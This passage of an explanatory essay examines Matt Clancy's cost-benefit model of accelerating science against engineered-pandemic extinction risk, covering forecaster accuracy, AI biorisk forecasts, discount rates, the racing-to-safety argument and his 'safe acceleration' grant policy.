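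Clancy favors the superforecasters over the experts at odds of three to one, so an estimate of the risk should still give the experts' forecasts some weight. Averaging the two groups' forecasts by those odds gives a *d* of about 0.011%, which is five times the superforecasters' figure but still far below break-even. It gives a *d_x* of about 0.0058%, which is 36 times the superforecasters' figure. Nearly all of this expected extinction risk comes from the one in four chance that the experts are right.

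### What later forecasts add

Research since 2024 has weakened the case for preferring the superforecasters, which is some reason to use a higher *d* than the superforecasters' estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) checked 38 XPT questions that had been resolved by then. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy was not clearly related to how worried people were about the long run. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports Clancy's use of medians.

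Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. People who underestimated AI may also have underestimated how much it will help attackers. But expecting faster change does not always make experts more accurate. They overestimated the growth of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air by even more than the superforecasters did.

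Newer forecasts deal with AI and epidemics directly, but they measure something different from *d*. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities in biology. The XPT's threshold of 1% of humanity is about 800 times higher. The 2025 forecast also includes accidents, and it covers the year 2028, roughly a decade before Clancy's time of perils.

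Converting the increase of 1.2 percentage points into *d* requires guessing how many people each epidemic would kill. If each killed 2% of humanity, Clancy's figure for a smaller XPT pandemic, the increase would add 0.024% a year, but most epidemics that pass the lower threshold would probably kill far fewer. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That is about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and adds only 0.00015% to each person's yearly risk of death, a fourteenth of the superforecasters' *d*. The experts' increase would reach the realistic model's break-even rate by itself only if each additional epidemic killed about 11% of humanity. The danger from AI companies releasing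 better models belongs in *d* only to the extent that a pause in science would delay it.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, a 2026 survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial of whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. The trial found no significant benefit. Superforecasters came closest to the result and virologists did worst, which favors Clancy's side of the dispute, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. After 65 of the respondents learned the outcome, their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The respondents said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times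 as likely to succeed.

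## Extinction, the long-run future and whether slower science would help

A pandemic that ended civilization would kill everyone alive and also destroy whatever would have followed the present epistemic regime. The model has so far left out that later period because a pause in science did not change anyone's chance of reaching it. If a year of science brings the danger forward by a year, that chance falls slightly, so the value of the later period affects the comparison between pausing and continuing.

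The 2% discount does not settle how much weight to give extinction, because the effect of extinction is predictable. As Clancy told 80,000 Hours, if people go extinct, they will still be extinct in a billion years.

### How much the future must be worth

Clancy adds a second term to the model. Let *B* be the value of a year of science as already calculated, and let *V\** be the total welfare expected after the present regime ends, averaged over good outcomes and bad ones. The net value of a year of science becomes

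B − d_x × (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − d_x)) × V*

The fraction in the middle is the chance that, once the danger has begun, people leave the present regime before a pandemic ends civilization. It is about 0.99 using the experts' forecasts and almost exactly 1 using the superforecasters', so the penalty is close to *d_x* times *V\**.

Clancy measures *V\** in world-years. One world-year is the welfare of everyone alive today over one year, or 8 billion people times 2 units each. The break-even future is then roughly *B* in world-years divided by *d_x*. In the realistic model with the experts' forecasts, science is worth 48x. Multiplying by $357 billion and dividing by 50,000 converts this to about 343 million units of welfare, which is 0.0214 world-years, or about eight days of the whole world's welfare. So the break-even value is

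0.0214 / 0.0002286 ≈ 94

and the factor of 0.99 raises it to 95. Anyone who accepts the experts' forecasts and thinks the future is worth more than 95 world-years should prefer the pause.

| Forecasts and model | Value of science | Break-even future, in world-years | Equivalent discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, realistic | 48x | 95 | 1.4% |
| Experts, simple | 239x | 472 | 0.45% |
| Superforecasters, realistic | 68x | 18,967 | 0.05% |
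| Superforecasters, simple | 326x | 90,964 | 0.02% |

The last column converts each threshold into a yearly discount rate, using Clancy's assumption of a constant population whose income grows by 1% a year. A reader should prefer the science if their own discount rate is higher than the one shown, and the pause if it is lower. Clancy gives the two rates for the realistic model, and the other two follow from his formula. The 1.4% rate corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.986. Clancy prints 0.99526 beside it, but that figure is left over from the 2023 version, in which the threshold was 432 world-years.

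The thresholds should be about a third higher, because Clancy calculates the penalty as if the danger started now but the benefits as if it started in 15 years. There is a 26% chance that the regime ends before then, in which case the extra year of danger never happens. Allowing for this raises the lowest threshold to roughly 130 world-years and the threshold for the superforecasters' realistic figure to roughly 26,000.

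Two other considerations lower the thresholds. Clancy's *d_x* comes from forecasts of human extinction, but his formula covers any pandemic that permanently ends advanced civilization, which must be at least as likely. A lower *p* has a much larger effect. At 0.95, the benefits of science in the realistic model fall below 7x, as calculated earlier, while the extinction penalty shrinks far less. Even with the superforecasters' forecasts and the 15-year delay, the break-even future would then be under about 4,300 world-years.

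### The dispute over discounting

Whether 19,000 world-years is a lot depends on what people expect of the future. Clancy cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who once said that a population of around 10 billion would last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Someone with that view should worry about extinction if the experts are right, but much less if the superforecasters are right. But if people were ten times as rich, a year of life would be worth about 4.3 units instead of 2, and 10,000 years of such lives would pass the superforecasters' threshold in the realistic model.

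Clancy also compares his equivalent discount rates with rates used by others. Tom Davidson used 0.2% in a study of research and development, and US government guidance from 2023 recommended 1.1% for the most distant effects. Under Clancy's assumptions, the future is worth about 1,750 world-years at Davidson's rate and about 130 at the government's. Both values are far below the superforecasters' thresholds. Davidson's rate gives a value well above both of the experts' thresholds, while the government's gives one that only just reaches the lower threshold once the 15-year delay is included.

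Some readers of the 2023 version thought this comparison absurd. At a constant discount rate of 0.47% a year, which then matched the experts' threshold, welfare 10,000 years from now counts for about two parts in 10²¹ as much as welfare today. By that reasoning, people 10,000 years ago should have given up all of today's civilization for a slightly better meal for one person. The same critics thought that even 100,000 world-years was an easy threshold to pass, since humanity would reach it in a century if people settled space and the population grew a thousandfold. The reader who argued this most forcefully did not want to halt science, but found the argument for continuing it unconvincing.

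Defenders of discounting replied that it accounts for our ignorance about the future. It is hard to forecast even ten years ahead, and nobody 10,000 years ago could have known which choices would preserve a distant civilization. A constant yearly risk of extinction also implies a constant discount rate. Another reply rejected total utilitarianism, the view that a world with more happy people is better in proportion to their number. Many philosophers and most of the public do not think that having a thousand times as many people would make humanity a thousand times more valuable.

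The second reply is stronger. People know about as little of the year 1,000,010 as of the year 1,000,000, so ignorance about the future does not keep growing at a steady rate. If the right discount rate is uncertain, the average of the possible weights declines more and more slowly, because the lowest rates come to dominate it. And Clancy says the effect of extinction is the one thing about the distant future that can be predicted. Someone who rejects total utilitarianism, however, can coherently think that a vast future is worth only a modest number of world-years.

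The objection affects Clancy's suggestion that ordinary discount rates make the superforecasters' thresholds hard to pass. It does not affect the thresholds themselves, because he derives them without discounting *V\**. Clancy had made the critics' point himself. He calls a zero discount rate an attractive moral stance, and calculates that even a one in a trillion chance of a billionfold larger population lasting billions of years is worth at least a million world-years. For anyone who accepts that calculation, the superforecasters' forecasts also support the pause, unless slowing science would not reduce the danger.

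### Whether the discoveries already exist

A pause in science can delay the danger only if the dangerous discoveries have not yet been made. Clancy considers the possibility that they are already in the published literature and that people only need good enough AI to help use them. In that case, AI companies would supply the AI whatever happened to academic biology, so a pause would give up the benefits of science without making anyone safer. In a version of the simple model in which the danger begins almost at once, science is worth 227x at the experts' peril rate if a pause can still delay the danger, and 305x if it is too late. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that he saw about a 50% chance that it is too late, but added that he is not a biologist.

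His own estimates suggest a higher chance. With his average lag of 20 years from discovery to technology, the discoveries behind a danger that begins in 2038 would date from about 2018, so a pause in 2023 would come too late to delay it. Lags vary, and a discovery that is easy to use could become dangerous much sooner. But the main model counts the full benefit of delaying the danger, even though the pause would come too late if the lag were average.

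The evidence on AI is mixed. Clancy relied on a 2023 experiment in which chatbots acted as tutors on dangerous biology. Critics faulted it for not comparing the chatbots with an ordinary search engine. The later trial with novices did make a comparison, and its results count against the idea that the AI of mid-2025 could turn published knowledge into practical skill, though newer models might. The experts surveyed in 2025 forecast a fivefold rise in risk from AI progress, with no mention of a new discovery in academic biology, so their answers fit the view that better AI could be enough to raise the risk without one.

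But that survey concerned epidemics that kill 100,000 people, and the case for pausing now depends on pandemics that end civilization. Existing knowledge might be enough to cause the first but not the second. Clancy assumes that nobody can yet cause extinction with an engineered pathogen, and neither the trial nor the survey tested whether that would require new science. So a pause now may be too late to prevent many of the deaths counted in *d* but still in time to affect *d_x*. AI could also make the missing discoveries itself, which a pause in academic science would not prevent. A 50% chance is a reasonable guess for the extinction question, but nobody has measured it.

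### Racing to safety

The other argument against slowing down is that science may both create the danger and end it. Clancy takes the idea from a 2020 growth model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people can invent ordinary technology or safety technology. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. Growth raises the yearly risk at first, but if growth is faster, people are rich enough to reduce that risk sooner, so the total risk can be lower. An earlier model by Chad Jones has a similar shift toward safety, and Jones found that health has taken a rising share of both research and total spending.

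In an example Clancy gave 80,000 Hours, the danger begins in ten years and a cure for everything arrives in 30, so people spend 20 years in danger. If science went twice as fast, the danger would begin in five years and the cure would arrive in 15, so people would spend only ten years in danger.

This works only if the acceleration lasts. A single extra year of science moves both dates forward equally and makes matters slightly worse, because transformative AI has one year less to arrive before the danger does. The model estimates the value of this kind of one-off gain, so the racing argument supports permanent reforms better than it supports the extra year of science in the thought experiment.

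Whether faster science helps also depends on *p*, the yearly chance of staying in the present regime, as Clancy notes. In his example, a small permanent acceleration reduces the expected time in danger only if the yearly chance of leaving that regime is below about 5.3%. (The expected time is proportional to *p*¹⁰ − *p*³⁰, and speeding up reduces it only when *p*²⁰ is more than a third.) At Clancy's 2%, acceleration does reduce it. Someone who expects transformative AI within a decade or so should prefer to wait for it, if they also expect it to remove the danger.

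Recent history offers some support for the idea that researchers would find countermeasures. Clancy cites one study which found that about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned Covid-19, up from essentially none the year before. Another found that the number of Covid-19 clinical trials was high even for a disease that could kill so many. The US institute for infectious diseases also got large funding increases in response to AIDS, and again when people feared bioterrorism in the 2000s. Researchers would also be likely to get a warning from a less deadly engineered pandemic. The experts' forecasts imply that engineered pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity are about 25 times as common as those that cause extinction, and the superforecasters' forecasts imply that they are about 500 times as common.

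However, a quick start on research does not guarantee a quick solution. AIDS took a long time to bring under control, and the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 drew on decades of earlier work. Rodriguez also pointed out that people who face the danger sooner have less time to prepare for it. Clancy agreed that this matters if the best defenses are stockpiles of protective equipment and monitoring systems that take time to build but need no new science. He thought new technology might matter more, since vaccines had worked better than lockdowns. He gave the racing argument a 50% chance of being right.

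Clancy has another argument that faster science favors defenders. Large organizations such as governments can afford new technology some years before small groups can. If the stock of capabilities grows by a fraction *g* each year and small groups lag by *T* years, then defenders who use the newest technology have (1 + g)ᵀ times as many capabilities as small-group attackers, and faster science widens that lead. AI could undo this by giving small groups the newest capabilities immediately. The argument also treats each defensive capability as cancelling an offensive one, which is doubtful when a single pathogen could require a new vaccine for billions of people.

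### The 6% estimate

Clancy combines these judgments into one probability. He gives the experts a 25% chance of being right about the size of the danger, and a 50% chance that new biology is still needed to bring it about. He then gives a 50% chance that faster science could not shorten it:

25% × 50% × 50% ≈ 6%

Clancy estimates a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk, and he concludes that faster science is more than 90% likely to be good. His estimate assumes that the risk is negligible if the superforecasters are right. That assumption fails for someone who values the future above the superforecasters' threshold. If the same two 50% chances apply for that person, the probability that faster science is a mistake rises to 25%.

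A small probability also doesn't decide the question when the possible loss is enormous. Clancy acknowledges this and says one could multiply his probabilities by the value of the future to reach an overall verdict. He declines to do so because he distrusts models that extrapolate far beyond historical experience and regards his own as a set of thought experiments for checking whether people's judgments are consistent.

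The multiplication is nevertheless worth doing, as a calculation from Clancy's figures and not one of his results. Weighting the realistic model's values by his odds gives 75% × 68x + 25% × 48x = 63x, or about 0.028 world-years. The expected extinction rate that a pause could avoid for a year is 6.25% × 0.02286%, or about 0.0014%. Then

0.028 / 0.0000143 ≈ 2,000 world-years

Including the 15-year delay raises this to about 2,700, and adding the small risk that the superforecasters estimate lowers it a little. The result is about 20 times the experts' threshold in the realistic model and a tenth of the superforecasters' threshold. It is slightly more than the future is worth at Davidson's 0.2% discount rate, but a reader who expects people to flourish for 10,000 years would favor the pause.

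The calculation leaves out the cases in which faster science lowers the risk, to which Clancy assigns another 6% probability. If the reduction in those cases were half as large as the increase in the others, the break-even future would double to 4,000 world-years. If the two were equally large, they would cancel, and no value of the future would justify the pause. Whether a pause is justified therefore depends heavily on how much time faster science would cut from the dangerous period, which Clancy does not estimate.

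### Pursuing speed and safety separately

Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as two parallel goals, with more weight on the first. For most grants, he would ignore the effect of faster science on catastrophic risk, except in fields where the danger is unusually obvious, such as research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He compares this approach to climate policy, where a government can cut taxes to raise growth and also subsidize renewable energy, instead of slowing the economy to reduce emissions. Economists generally recommend a separate policy for each problem.

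The study changed how Clancy's program at Open Philanthropy made grants. While he was working on it, the program assumed by default that a grant might do harm, and it funded some social science because few people worry about its misuse. Afterwards, he told 80,000 Hours, the program assumed that faster science was probably good, but consulted the organization's biosecurity team about possible dangers and started a small effort to reduce technological risk. He called this "safe acceleration". Some of his colleagues still doubted that faster science was good by itself, but most accepted it in combination with work on safety.

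That combination is easier to defend than Clancy's 6%, because it can work even for someone who places an enormous value on the future. Once the danger begins, the present regime lasts another 50 years on average, so one more year of danger adds about 2% to the total risk of extinction. Clancy therefore shows that a program that speeds up science by a year doesn't raise that total if it also cuts the yearly rate by about 2%. Ordinary medical progress would not be enough, since he estimates that a year of science reduces the yearly risk of death by about 0.26%, and an equal cut in *d_x* would raise the thresholds by only about 17%. A program aimed directly at pandemics could plausibly do better.

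But pursuing faster science and safety separately requires policies that reduce the risk, and Clancy says he has not studied them closely. The climate comparison is reassuring only because renewable energy works. If the best available safety grants reduced the danger by less than faster science increased it, pursuing both goals would leave people less safe than pursuing neither.

Clancy still treats risk as a separate problem when he values progress. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026), he considers a single year in which US growth per person rises from 2% to 2.1% and life expectancy improves by a corresponding amount. He values this at about $1.2 trillion, with $765 billion from income and $479 billion from health, and deducts nothing for catastrophic risk. His approach sets no minimum for spending on safety, so a funder could follow it, speed up science by a year and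 still cut the yearly extinction rate by much less than the 2% needed to offset the speed-up.
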